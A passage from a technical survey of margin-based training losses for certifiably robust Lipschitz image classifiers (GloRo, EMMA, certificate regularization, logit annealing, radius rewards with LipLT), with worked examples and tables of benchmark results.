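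| Target radius | Push at margin 0 | Push at margin 0.20, enough for 36/255 | Push at margin 0.60, enough for 108/255 | Push at margin 1.41, enough for radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 0.997 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 1/4 | 0.997 | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 0.997 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.994 | 0.99 |

With a target of 1/16, the gradient of the loss is almost zero by the time an example reaches the margin needed to certify a radius of 36/255. With a target of 4, the gradient is almost the same size for easy and difficult examples, so the network can reduce the loss as much by enlarging an already ample margin as by correcting a mistake. This is consistent with the lower clean accuracy at a target of 4.

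#### What the ablation leaves open

The offset and temperature change together in these experiments, with u/t always equal to 4√2 (about 5.66), so their separate effects can't be determined. Since a temperature of t corresponds to a Lipschitz constant of 1/t, the results also apply to networks with constants of 64, 16, 4, 1 and 1/4, all trained with an offset of 5.66.

Brau and colleagues state that higher temperatures improve certified accuracy at large radii but reduce clean accuracy. The formula supports this, since a higher temperature maintains the push on examples whose margins already exceed the offset. With an offset of u = √2/4, raising the temperature t from 1/16 to 1/4 increases the push at a margin of 0.60 from 0.02 to 0.27. But confirming the effect on accuracy would require varying the temperature while holding the offset fixed.

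### A choice for a test radius of 36/255

Suppose the certificate has to cover a radius of 36/255, or 0.141. With a computed bound, the simplest choice is c = 0.141. If L is currently 4, the added margin is √2 · 0.141 · 4 = 0.80, and it changes with L during training.

In a 1-Lipschitz network, the same target radius c gives a fixed offset of √2c, or about 0.20. Brau and colleagues describe this formula as typical. Keeping Prach and Lampert's ratio of offset to temperature gives a temperature of t = c/4, or about 0.035. Doubling the target radius, as in the LiResNet schedule, gives an offset of 0.40 and a temperature of 0.07.

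In the ablation, the target radius closest to 0.141 is 1/4, which gives 77.4% clean accuracy and 63.0% certified accuracy at 36/255, but only 33.0% at 108/255. With a target of 0.141, certified accuracy at 108/255 would probably be lower, somewhere between 3.3% and 33.0%.

Raising the target radius from 1/4 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 7.0 percentage points and certified accuracy at radius 36/255 by 0.4 points, but raises certified accuracy at 108/255 by 14.9 points. The 0.4-point difference is too small to matter, because Prach and Lampert's main results for the same network with the default settings are 0.4 to 0.8 points lower than in the ablation.

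If only clean accuracy and certified accuracy at 36/255 matter, a target near 1/4 is therefore the better choice. If larger perturbations also matter, a target near 1 is worth the loss in clean accuracy. For a different network or dataset, a practical approach is to try target radii of 0.14, 0.28, 0.56 and 1.1, with t = c/4 for a 1-Lipschitz network, and compare certified accuracy on validation images. Choosing the target on the test images would inflate the final result.

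### Different radii for different mistakes

A single target radius treats all mistakes as equally serious. Tsuzuku and colleagues suggest setting a separate radius c_yi for each pair of classes y and i, since distinguishing humans from cats will matter more than distinguishing Angora cats from Persian cats. For an example of class y, training would then add √2 · c_yi · L to the logit of each non-target class i.

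A loss of at most log 2 would then prove that, for each pair, the logit of class i cannot overtake that of class y within a distance of c_yi. So a network could guarantee a large radius against confusing a human with a cat without having to separate the two breeds of cat by the same distance.

Tsuzuku and colleagues also suggest combining their method with adversarial training and using a smaller c, or none, for images that an attack has already perturbed. A smaller c is consistent with the original goal, because if an image has a certified radius of c, the prediction at a point a distance d away is guaranteed to stay the same only within c − d of that point. They tested neither extension.

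## Giving each class its own margin

When the target radius is raised gradually, every training example still gets the same radius. But at any point in training, the network can already certify some images at that radius while it still misclassifies others, and the full margin can do harm on images that are far from meeting it. Tsuzuku and colleagues found that training was more stable when they added the margin only to correctly classified examples. Later work gives each non-target class its own margin.

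### Why the full margin rewards shrinking the logits

Write κ_i for the radius that the pairwise certificate gives against class i alone:

κ_i = (z_y − z_i) / K_yi

The certified radius is the smallest κ_i, and κ_i is negative if class i is ahead of the target.

Suppose the loss adds the full pairwise margin, c · K_yi, to every non-target logit. Class i then contributes exp(z_i − z_y + c · K_yi) to the sum inside the logarithm. Since z_y − z_i = κ_i · K_yi, the exponent equals

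(c − κ_i) · K_yi

Training can lower this number by raising κ_i, which is the purpose of the method. But when κ_i is below c, training can also lower it by shrinking K_yi and leaving κ_i unchanged. For example, multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by 0.9 shrinks K_yi and lowers the loss without changing any certified radius.

For instance, in a two-class problem with K_yi = 2 and c = 0.5, an example with κ_i = 0.3 has an exponent of 0.4 and a loss of 0.913. Shrinking the last layer by 10% lowers the loss to 0.889. On a misclassified example with κ_i = −0.3, the same change lowers the loss from 1.784 to 1.653.

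Shrinking also lowers ordinary cross-entropy, but only on misclassified examples, and by less. In the misclassified example, cross-entropy would fall by 0.038 instead of 0.131. The full margin makes this reduction larger and extends it to every correctly classified example that falls short of the target radius. Early in training, nearly all correctly classified examples fall short of it.

A 1-Lipschitz network's fixed offset largely removes this reward, which may be why Prach and Lampert could train their AOL networks with the same full offset on every image.

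### The 2018 stabilizer

The stabilizer is the factor α = M/m, cut off below at 0 and above at 1, by which Tsuzuku and colleagues multiplied the margin m in their experiments. It depends on the logits and on L, but Tsuzuku and colleagues treat it as a constant when they compute the gradient. This detail is essential. Write v for the runner-up class. When M is between 0 and m, the addition is αm = z_y − z_v, and the loss has the value

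log(2 + Σ_{i≠y,v} exp(z_i − z_v))

The target's logit has cancelled out, so if the gradient passed through α, that logit would get no gradient and training would lower the loss by raising the runner-up's logit. Holding α constant leaves the loss's value unchanged, but gradient descent then raises the target's logit, lowers the others and lowers L.

Holding α constant also removes the reward for shrinking the logits, at least for the runner-up. The runner-up's exponent is zero and stays zero if the logits and L shrink together. It decreases only if M increases relative to L, which increases the certified radius.

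This rule's weakness is that one number, α, controls the margin for every class. If the runner-up is close behind the target, α is small, so classes much further behind also get a small margin, even if the network could certify the example against them at the full radius. If any class is ahead of the target, no class gets a margin.

### GloRo and the single strongest rival

The GloRo ("globally robust") loss of Leino and colleagues leaves the original logits unchanged and adds one for an artificial class, ⊥. If the network predicts class j, the new logit is z_⊥ = max_{i≠j} (z_i + c · K_ji), the largest rival logit after the full margin is added to each. The network certifies its prediction at radius c when z_j is larger than z_⊥. Otherwise it outputs ⊥, which means the prediction is not certified. Since ⊥ is never the correct label, training with standard cross-entropy over the N + 1 classes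 pushes z_⊥ down, which lowers both the strongest rival's logit and the Lipschitz bound.

This loss applies the full margin even to misclassified examples. For these examples, the strongest competitor of the predicted class may be the target. Then z_⊥ − z_y = c · K_jy, which contains no logits, so the extra class only pushes down the Lipschitz bound K_jy and doesn't help correct the mistake.

In the paper that introduced the LiResNet architecture, Hu and colleagues found another fault, which is that the added margin acts on only one rival at a time. Suppose the target has a logit of 0, two rivals have logits of −0.1 and −0.2, and the full margin is 1 for both. The derivative of the GloRo loss is 0.65 with respect to the first rival's logit and 0.16 with respect to the second's. Once training has pushed the first rival's logit below the second's, it mostly lowers the second, and the first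 may rise again. Hu and colleagues compare this to a game of "whack-a-mole".

To see how often this happens, they trained a LiResNet with a variant of the GloRo loss and recorded the class with the second-highest logit for each training image. During the first 100 passes through the data, this class changed from one pass to the next for more than 30% of the images in the 200-class Tiny-ImageNet, but for only about 10% of those in CIFAR-10.

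These figures show that the strongest rival changes often when there are many classes, but they don't show that the changes slow training. Some of the changes may be unrelated to the loss. Hu and colleagues randomly crop, flip and otherwise alter the training images, so the network may see a different version of the same image on each pass, and that alone could change the strongest rival.

### EMMA

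Hu and colleagues' remedy is a loss called Efficient Margin Maximization, or EMMA. It gives every non-target class its own margin, based on how far the network has already got against that class. For each class i, training computes κ_i and clips it to lie between 0 and the target radius:

c_i = κ_i, but at least 0 and at most c

It then adds c_i · K_yi to the logit of class i, and the loss is

ℓ = −log [ exp(z_y) / (exp(z_y) + Σ_{i≠y} exp(z_i + c_i · K_yi)) ]

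The gradient passes through K_yi but not through c_i, which is treated as a constant, as with the 2018 stabilizer. The addition has a different effect in each of three cases.

| Position of class i | Value of κ_i | Added to its logit | Logit after the addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level with the target or ahead of it | 0 or less | Nothing | Unchanged |
| Behind the target, but too close to certify at c | Between 0 and c | z_y − z_i | Exactly z_y |
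| Far enough behind to certify at c | c or more | c · K_yi | At most z_y |

When a class's logit is above the target's, the loss against that class is ordinary cross-entropy, so training first tries to correct the prediction. Once the class's logit falls below the target's, the radius used in its margin grows with κ_i up to a maximum of c. The margin added to its logit changes continuously, so the loss does not jump when a class moves from one case to another.

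If the gradient passed through c_i, the raised logit of a class in the middle row would equal z_y whatever the weights were, as Hu and colleagues point out. The loss would then not push that class further from the target.

In the middle row, the exponent for class i is (c_i − κ_i) · K_yi, with c_i held constant. If q_i is the softmax probability of class i after adding the margin, the derivative of the loss with respect to κ_i is −q_i · K_yi. The derivative with respect to K_yi at fixed κ_i is q_i · (c_i − κ_i), which is zero because c_i = κ_i. For a class that is behind the target but still too close, EMMA therefore pushes only towards a larger radius. The full margin would add the term q_i · (c − κ_i), which is the reward for shrinking the logits.

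In the example with rivals at −0.1 and −0.2, EMMA raises both to 0, the same value as the target. Each then gets a push of 0.33, so training lowers both at the same time.

#### EMMA as a class-by-class stabilizer

If every K_yi equals √2 · L, EMMA adds z_y − z_i, clipped to the range [0, m], to the logit of each non-target class i. The 2018 stabilizer adds the smallest of these amounts, αm, to every non-target logit. The two losses are therefore identical when there are only two classes. They also agree on any example that meets the full margin against every other class, because both then add m to every non-target logit.

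The two rules differ most on misclassified examples. Suppose the target's logit ranks second among 1,000 classes. The 2018 rule adds no margin to the other 999 logits, because α is zero, while EMMA still adds margins to all of them except the one ahead of the target. This could matter a great deal on hard datasets. The best ImageNet network that Hu and colleagues trained with EMMA classified 45.6% of test images correctly. If accuracy were similar on the training images, the 2018 rule would add no margin for more than half of them.

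Hu and colleagues compare EMMA with the fixed-margin form of the 2018 loss but not with the stabilizer. Their experiments therefore can't show how much of the gain comes from treating the classes separately and how much comes from reducing the margin on examples that cannot meet it.

#### What a low EMMA loss proves

A loss below log 2 still implies that the example has a certified radius of at least c. If some class has κ_i below c, its raised logit is at least z_y, so the target's softmax probability is at most 1/2 and the loss is at least log 2.

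The inequality has to be strict, unlike with the full margin, because with two classes every correctly classified example with a radius below c has a loss of exactly log 2.

Every uncertified example still has a loss of at least log 2, so the share of uncertified examples in a sample is at most the mean loss divided by log 2. This bound is at least as tight as the one from the full pairwise margin, because EMMA never adds more to a logit than the full margin does.

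However, the EMMA loss is no longer an upper bound on the cross-entropy that an attacker can cause within the target radius. For a two-class linear classifier with K_yi = 2 and c = 0.5, an example with a logit margin of 0.1 has an EMMA loss of 0.693. A perturbation of length 0.5 can reduce the margin to −0.9, which raises the ordinary cross-entropy to 1.241. The full-margin loss is also 1.241, so it covers the worst case. The EMMA loss becomes an upper bound again once it falls below log 2, because every class then has the full margin.

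For the same reason, the loss can be a poor measure of progress. If the logits of all N − 1 other classes are below the target class's logit but too close to it to certify the target radius, the loss is log N, the same as a constant predictor's, whether the certified radius is 1% or 99% of the target radius. Training can therefore enlarge many radii while the loss hardly changes, so certified accuracy on validation images is a better guide.

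### A worked example with three classes

Suppose again that the logits are 2.0 for the target and 1.2 and 0.3 for the other two classes, with L = 1.5. Let every K_yi equal √2 · 1.5 = 2.121, and let the target radius be 0.5. The full margin is then 0.5 · 2.121 = 1.061.

The radii against the two rivals are

κ = 0.8 / 2.121 = 0.377 and κ = 1.7 / 2.121 = 0.801

The certified radius is the smaller of the two, 0.377, so the example misses the target radius of 0.5 only because of the nearer rival. EMMA leaves 0.377 as it is and clips 0.801 to 0.5. It adds 0.377 · 2.121 = 0.8 to the nearer rival's logit, which raises it to 2.0, equal to the target class's logit. The farther rival's logit gets the full margin of 0.5 · 2.121 = 1.061 and rises to 1.361. The loss is log(1 + e^0 + e^(−0.639)) = 0.927.

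The next table compares the losses. The "push" on a rival is the derivative of the loss with respect to its original logit.

| Loss | Added to 1.2 | Added to 0.3 | Value of the loss | Push on the nearer rival | Push on the farther rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 0 | 0 | 0.490 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Full margin | 1.061 | 1.061 | 1.039 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| 2018 stabilizer | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.878 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
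| GloRo | Extra class at 2.261 | None | 1.075 | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| EMMA | 0.8 | 1.061 | 0.927 | 0.40 | 0.21 |

The 2018 stabilizer reduces both additions to 0.8, although the farther rival already meets the full margin. EMMA reduces only the nearer rival's addition, so its loss lies between the stabilizer's loss and the loss with the full margin. GloRo concentrates its push on the nearer rival and pushes the farther one less than ordinary cross-entropy would.

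If training raises the target's logit to 2.3 and changes nothing else, the leads become 1.1 and 2.0. Both exceed 1.061, so the example has a certified radius above 0.5. The full margin, the 2018 stabilizer and EMMA now add the same amounts, so all three give a loss of 0.855.

### Tests of EMMA

Hu and colleagues compared EMMA with GloRo-TRADES, a variant of the GloRo loss that Leino and colleagues had found to certify more images than plain cross-entropy with the extra class. GloRo-TRADES is the sum of ordinary cross-entropy on the original logits and a second term, multiplied by a fixed weight λ, that measures how much adding the extra class changes the network's output probabilities. The user therefore sets the balance between accuracy and robustness in advance by choosing λ, whereas in EMMA the balance shifts for each example and class as κ_i grows.

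The comparison used a LiResNet with 12 blocks of 256 channels and a convolutional network with an ordinary convolution in place of each block. Certified accuracy is measured at a radius of 36/255.

| Dataset | Classes | Network | Clean accuracy, GloRo-TRADES | Clean accuracy, EMMA | Certified accuracy, GloRo-TRADES | Certified accuracy, EMMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | Convolutional | 71.7% | 72.5% | 58.8% | 59.2% |
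| CIFAR-10 | 10 | LiResNet | 79.6% | 80.4% | 66.2% | 66.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | Convolutional | 53.4% | 50.6% | 34.0% | 35.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | LiResNet | 57.8% | 54.2% | 37.3% | 37.8% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | Convolutional | 42.2% | 40.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | LiResNet | 45.8% | 43.6% | 28.8% | 30.0% |

EMMA has the higher certified accuracy in all six rows, but the gains are modest. For LiResNet they grow with the number of classes, from 0.1 percentage points to 0.5 and then 1.2. (Hu and colleagues also give the last EMMA result as 30.3%, which would make the gain 1.5 points.) The gains for the convolutional network are less regular, at 0.4, 1.0 and 0.8 points. Hu and colleagues think the results support their explanation that changes in the strongest rival class hold training back. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the datasets differ in more than the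 number of classes. For example, Tiny-ImageNet's images have four times as many pixels as CIFAR's.

On the datasets with 100 and 200 classes, EMMA also lowers clean accuracy by 2.2 to 3.6 points. Of the Tiny-ImageNet images that LiResNet classifies correctly, it certifies 63% after training with GloRo-TRADES and 69% after training with EMMA. A larger target radius can also raise certified accuracy while lowering clean accuracy. Hu and colleagues report only one setting of each loss, so GloRo-TRADES might close part of the gap with a larger radius or a larger λ.

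The runs with the full pairwise margin, which tended to underfit, also had a notably larger gap between clean and certified accuracy. This is the most direct evidence that reducing the margin on difficult examples helps, but the paper gives no figures for it.

Later papers have used EMMA without isolating its effect. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, by Hu and colleagues, explores architectures, ways to control the Lipschitz constant and synthetic training images, but not the choice of loss. With extra orthogonal layers and better synthetic images, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255 rose from about 70% to 78.1%. The change from GloRo-TRADES to EMMA had added less than half a percentage point on the same dataset.

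Lai and colleagues keep EMMA in networks built mostly from orthogonal layers, with a target radius of 108/255 on the CIFAR datasets and 72/255 on ImageNet. They use it to regularize the first convolution, whose norm is unconstrained, and on ImageNet six more unconstrained layers after it. They also add logit annealing, which weakens the loss on examples that already have large margins. Their ablations vary the annealing and the type of layer but never remove EMMA, so the 2023 comparison remains the main evidence for what EMMA contributes.

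## Rewarding large margins and easing off on examples that have them

EMMA lowers the requirement for training examples that cannot yet meet the target radius. Other losses change how strongly examples with already large margins influence training. In a 1-Lipschitz network, an image's distance to the decision boundary limits its margin, and moving the boundary away from one image may bring it closer to another. Brau and colleagues therefore describe margin losses as policies for allocating a fixed budget of margin.

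### Certificate regularization

Singla and colleagues thought that cross-entropy stops enlarging margins too early. Their remedy, certificate regularization, rewards the margin itself:

ℓ = −log p_y − γ · max(M, 0)

Here M is the logit margin and γ is a positive number that the user chooses. The reward applies only to correctly classified examples. It has no target radius, so increasing M lowers the loss however large M already is. The method needs a network with a fixed L, because otherwise the network could lower the loss without limit by scaling up its logits, which would not increase the certified radii.

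With two classes, the size of the gradient with respect to the margin M is 1/(1 + e^M) for a misclassified example and 1/(1 + e^M) + γ for a correctly classified one. Lai and colleagues object to the jump at M = 0, where the gradient doubles from 0.5 to 1.0 if γ = 0.5. When they plotted the loss for small changes to the weights, they found abrupt steps where the reward switched on, and they argue that these steps make training unstable. A jump in the gradient need not be harmful, since ReLU has one too. It is odder that a barely correct example gets a gradient twice as large as a barely wrong one.

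They also object that already safe examples dominate training, because the gradient of the reward with respect to p_y grows without limit as p_y approaches 1. This overstates the problem, because p_y hardly responds to the logits when it is close to 1. The derivative of M with respect to p_y is 1/(p_y(1 − p_y)), and the derivative of p_y with respect to M is p_y(1 − p_y), so the two cancel. The gradient of the reward with respect to the margin M is therefore γ for every correct example.

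Even a constant push can shift training toward examples that already have large margins. Suppose that 80% of a batch has a margin of 1.5 and the other 20% has a margin of −0.5. The large-margin examples supply 54% of the total push under cross-entropy, and 81% with γ = 0.5. Lai and colleagues also observed that networks trained with this reward tend to have larger margins but lower clean accuracy.

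### The logit annealing loss

Lai and colleagues start from Prach and Lampert's offset loss and multiply it by a factor that shrinks as an example becomes safer:

ℓ = −t · (1 − q_y)^β · log q_y

Here q_y is the target's softmax probability after subtracting the offset u from its logit and dividing all the logits by the temperature t. The factor comes from the focal loss, which Lin and colleagues introduced in 2017 for object detection. Setting β = 0 gives the offset loss again. The defaults are u = 2, t = 0.75 and β = 5. In a 1-Lipschitz network, an offset of 2 corresponds to a target radius of 1.41, ten times the smallest usual test radius.

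The table works out the loss for two examples in a two-class problem.

| | Hard example, margin 0.1 | Easy example, margin 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Target probability q_y | 0.074 | 0.339 |
| Offset loss | 1.957 | 0.811 |
| Annealing factor (1 − q_y)^5 | 0.682 | 0.126 |
| Logit annealing loss | 1.336 | 0.102 |

Under the offset loss, the hard example costs 2.4 times as much as the easy one. Annealing raises the ratio to 13.

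Training follows the gradient, though, and not the value of the loss. With two classes, the push is

(1 − q_y)^β · [(1 − q_y) − β · q_y · log q_y]

The second term in the brackets is positive and appears because a larger margin also shrinks the annealing factor. The next table compares the push for four losses, with γ = 0.5 for certificate regularization and the defaults above for the last two columns.

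| Margin | Cross-entropy | With certificate regularization | Offset loss | Logit annealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.97 | 1.30 |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 1.26 |
| 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 1.08 |
| 1.0 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| 1.5 | 0.18 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| 2.0 | 0.12 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.07 |

Certificate regularization pushes a misclassified example with a margin of −0.5 no harder than a very safe one with a margin of 2.0, while logit annealing pushes the misclassified example about 19 times as hard as the safe one. However, logit annealing eases off late, and its push is still above 1 at a margin of 0.6, which is enough to certify a radius of 108/255 when L = 1.

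A low mean logit annealing loss still limits the share of uncertified examples. When L = 1, every example without a certificate at 36/255 has a loss of at least 1.21, so the share of such examples is at most the mean loss divided by 1.21. This limit can be much tighter than the one from the offset loss, because examples with large margins add less to the mean. If every example had a margin of 1.5, the limit would be 8% with the annealing loss and 43% with the offset loss.

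### Can a Lipschitz network enlarge every margin?

Lai and colleagues also give a theoretical argument against rewarding every margin. It uses the ramp loss, which is 1 for a misclassified example, 0 for an example with a margin of at least τ, and falls in a straight line between them. It also uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions in a class can match random plus and minus signs attached to the training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ,

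mean ramp loss on the training set ≥ P_e − 2ℛ − 3 · √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

P_e is the probability that the network misclassifies a new example, ℛ is the complexity of the ramp losses that such networks can produce, and n is the number of training examples. This is a rearranged form of a standard generalization bound. If the error on new data can exceed the training loss by at most some amount, then the training loss must be at least that error minus that amount.

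To connect this to the Lipschitz constant, Lai and colleagues bound the complexity:

ℛ ≤ (L / τ) · (average length of an input)

A smaller L lowers this limit on ℛ, and a smaller ℛ raises the lower bound on the ramp loss. The same bound applies to certificate regularization, because its reward term equals the ramp loss minus 1 if τ is the largest margin and γ = 1/τ. They conclude that a Lipschitz network cannot keep enlarging all its margins, and that training should use the network's limited capacity where it helps most.

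The lower bound applies only to the mean ramp loss. If P_e = 0.20, ℛ = 0.05, n = 50,000 and δ = 0.01, that mean is at least 0.08. A network could meet this bound exactly by giving every example a margin of 0.92τ, or by giving 92% of them the full margin τ and misclassifying the rest. The inequality therefore doesn't prove that one example's margin can grow only if another's shrinks, or that shifting effort to harder examples will certify more of them. It also gives no reason to prefer one training loss over another, since it holds for any network in the class, however it was trained.

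It is also unclear whether the floor is above zero in practice. A CIFAR-10 image whose colour values are all 0.5 has a length of about 28. With L = 1 and τ = 1, the limit on ℛ is also about 28, although the complexity of losses between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 1/2. Putting 28 into the inequality gives a floor of about −55, which every network satisfies. The true complexity may be much smaller, but the proof does not estimate it.

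The idea of a limited budget has better support. Two nearby images with different labels restrict each other's certified radii whatever the loss, and Lai and colleagues found that no training example reached a margin above 2.0, even when they increased γ.

### Tests of logit annealing

To see how each loss distributes its certificates, Lai and colleagues compared the certified radii of three networks on CIFAR-100.

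| Loss | Median radius | Variance | Skewness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.258 | 0.073 | 1.21 |
| Cross-entropy with certificate regularization | 0.275 | 0.100 | 1.48 |
| Logit annealing | 0.284 | 0.080 | 1.05 |

These medians appear to cover only correctly classified images, because fewer than a quarter of all test images in comparable runs have a certified radius of 0.28. Certificate regularization raises the median by 7% but the variance by 37%, and its higher skewness indicates a longer tail of very large radii. Logit annealing raises the median by 10% and the variance by only 9%. We would expect this pattern if certificate regularization keeps enlarging the radii of examples that are already safe. The network trained with logit annealing certified the most images at every radius up to about 0.6.

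Lai and colleagues also replaced certificate regularization with logit annealing in small networks with three kinds of orthogonal layer. Certified accuracy at 36/255 rose in 15 of 16 comparisons on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet and stayed the same in the other. The largest gain was 1.1 percentage points.

The results for their main network, BRONet, are more mixed. BRONet consists mostly of BRO layers and comes in a medium (M) and a large (L) version for the CIFAR datasets. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after adding logit annealing, for networks trained without generated images.

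| Dataset | Network | Clean | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet-M | 80.5 → 81.2 | 68.9 → 69.7 | 56.3 → 55.6 | 42.7 → 40.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet-L | 81.0 → 81.6 | 70.2 → 70.6 | 57.1 → 57.2 | 43.0 → 42.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet-M | 53.3 → 54.1 | 40.0 → 40.1 | 28.3 → 28.5 | 19.2 → 19.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet-L | 53.6 → 54.3 | 40.2 → 40.2 | 28.6 → 29.1 | 19.2 → 20.3 |
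| Tiny-ImageNet | BRONet | 40.5 → 41.2 | 26.9 → 29.0 | 17.1 → 19.0 | 10.1 → 12.1 |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 48.8 → 49.3 | 36.4 → 37.6 | 25.8 → 27.9 | 17.5 → 19.6 |

Clean accuracy rises in every row. The gains in certified accuracy are largest on Tiny-ImageNet and ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, logit annealing lowers certified accuracy at radius 108/255 by 2.0 points for BRONet-M and 0.5 for BRONet-L. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that their results at large radii are less consistent. They tuned the loss on a small network trained on CIFAR-100 and kept those settings for the other datasets.

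For ImageNet they also added their changes one at a time, starting from LiResNet. The loss alone raised certified accuracy at 36/255 from 35.3% to 36.6%. Replacing a learned downsampling layer with a fixed pooling layer then raised it to 37.1%, and adding the BRO layers raised it to 37.6%. The loss accounted for 1.3 of the 2.3 points gained. The order of the changes could have affected this figure, but the ImageNet row above shows almost the same gain, 1.2 points, when the loss is added last.

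#### Is it the annealing that helps?

The loss differs from cross-entropy in its offset, temperature and annealing factor. Training with β = 0 and the same offset and temperature would isolate the effect of the annealing factor, but Lai and colleagues do not report such a run. They did try four positive values of β on a small CIFAR-100 network.

| β | Clean | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
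|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.6% | 35.5% | 24.4% | 17.2% |
| 3 | 48.6% | 35.7% | 24.8% | 16.7% |
| 5 | 49.1% | 35.6% | 24.5% | 16.4% |
| 7 | 49.0% | 35.7% | 24.3% | 16.1% |

Stronger annealing makes almost no difference at 36/255. A similar network trained with plain cross-entropy certified 34.1% at that radius, so most of the gain is already present at β = 1, when the factor is mild. The offset and temperature may well account for most of that gain.

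At 108/255, certified accuracy falls steadily as β grows. This fits the purpose of the loss, since stronger annealing puts less weight on enlarging margins that are already large. It may also help explain the worse results on CIFAR-10, and it suggests that a smaller β is better when large radii matter.

### Rewarding the certified radius directly

Certificate regularization rewards the logit margin. In *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues instead reward a lower bound on the certified radius, so their method also works when the Lipschitz constant L can change.

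The certified radius is the smallest of the pairwise radii κ_i. A reward for that one alone would act on one rival at a time, as the GloRo loss does. Fazlyab and colleagues use a smooth version that includes every rival:

R_soft = −(1/s) · log Σ_{i≠y} exp(−s · κ_i)

The parameter s controls the smoothing. R_soft never exceeds the certified radius and falls short of it by at most log(N − 1)/s, where N is the number of classes. In the earlier three-class example, the radii against the two rivals were 0.377 and 0.801. With s = 5, R_soft is 0.354, and 89% of its gradient with respect to the two radii goes to the nearer rival's radius.

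The training loss for a correctly classified example is

ℓ = −log p_y − λ · R_soft

The reward applies only to correctly classified examples whose certified radius does not exceed a cut-off. All other examples get ordinary cross-entropy. For CIFAR-10, λ is 15 and the cut-off is 0.2, which is above the test radius of 0.141. Like logit annealing, the method eases off on examples that already have large margins, but it does so abruptly rather than gradually.

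Unlike the full added margin, this reward gives no incentive to shrink the logits and L together, because shrinking them together leaves every κ_i unchanged. Misclassified examples also put no direct pressure on L. The reward is linear in R_soft, so it has the same weight for every correct example below the cut-off, although the word "dynamic" in the paper's title suggests that the most vulnerable examples get the most weight. Fazlyab and colleagues considered a curved reward that favours the smallest radii and saw no significant improvement.

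#### A tighter bound for the same network

The regularizer depends on K_yi, so a loose bound would make it too strict. Fazlyab and colleagues therefore tighten the product of layer norms with a method called LipLT. It uses the fact that the slope of ReLU is always between 0 and 1. ReLU can be split into a linear part, x/2, and a remainder with a Lipschitz constant of only 1/2. The linear part lets neighbouring weight matrices multiply directly, so the bound can take account of directions that one layer stretches and the next does not. For a layer A, a ReLU and a layer B, the bound is

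½ · ‖BA‖ + ½ · ‖B‖ · ‖A‖

This is never larger than the product ‖B‖ · ‖A‖, because ‖BA‖ is never larger than that product.

The three-layer network used earlier to illustrate power iteration has a true Lipschitz constant of 1.5 and a product bound of 4.5. LipLT lowers the bound to 2.81, which raises the basic certificate's radius for the same input from 0.141 to 0.226 without changing the weights.

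The difference can be larger on trained networks. For an MNIST network trained with this method, the product rule gave an average pairwise bound of 266, while LipLT gave 64. At a radius of 1.58, the product rule certified barely 1% of the images and LipLT certified more than 60%.

#### Results

Fazlyab and colleagues compared their method's certified accuracy with that of GloRo and an earlier method that computes a separate Lipschitz bound around each image. All three methods used small convolutional networks of similar size.

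| Dataset | Radius | Radius reward with LipLT | GloRo | Local Lipschitz bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.58 | 63.4% | 50.1% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 64.2% | 58.4% | 60.7% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 36/255 | 18.0% | 22.4% | 23.4% |

The new method clearly leads on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On Tiny-ImageNet, its result is 5.4 points below the best in the comparison, though Fazlyab and colleagues describe it as on par. Its clean accuracy there was 24.0%, compared with 36.9% for the local method. Tiny-ImageNet's 200 classes form 19,900 pairs, so pairwise bounds take more computation, and the researchers used a coarser bound for the last layer.

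The comparison with GloRo changes both the loss and the bound, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from rewarding the radius. The two bounds differ by a factor of four on MNIST, which suggests that the tighter bound matters a lot.

### Where recent gains have come from

The next table uses Lai and colleagues' results to compare the loss with other sources of progress. It starts with LiResNet trained on the original images alone, then adds generated images, then adds logit annealing, and finally replaces LiResNet with BRONet. Diffusion models produced the generated images, which resemble the training set. There were 4 million for CIFAR-10, 1 million for CIFAR-100 and 2 million for ImageNet.

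| Dataset | Test radius | LiResNet | With generated images | With logit annealing as well | BRONet instead of LiResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 69.8% | 78.1% | 78.1% | 78.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 | 42.9% | 53.1% | 54.2% | 54.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 36/255 | 40.2% | 48.4% | 48.9% | 49.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 108/255 | 19.2% | 26.5% | 27.6% | 27.2% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 | 35.3% | 38.4% | 39.4% | 40.7% |
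| ImageNet | 108/255 | 16.9% | 18.9% | 20.6% | 21.6% |

On both CIFAR datasets, generated images account for nearly all of the improvement at 36/255. The loss adds nothing on CIFAR-10 and half a point on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet it adds 1.0 of the 5.4 points. It adds more at 108/255, between 1.1 and 1.7 points. At that radius it helps even on CIFAR-10, where it had lowered BRONet's accuracy without generated images. More training data may explain the change, but the two tests also used different networks.

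Such gains from generated data will not continue indefinitely. Brau and colleagues cite CIFAR-10 measurements in which doubling the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy, so each further gain of that size requires doubling the set again.

#### LipNeXt

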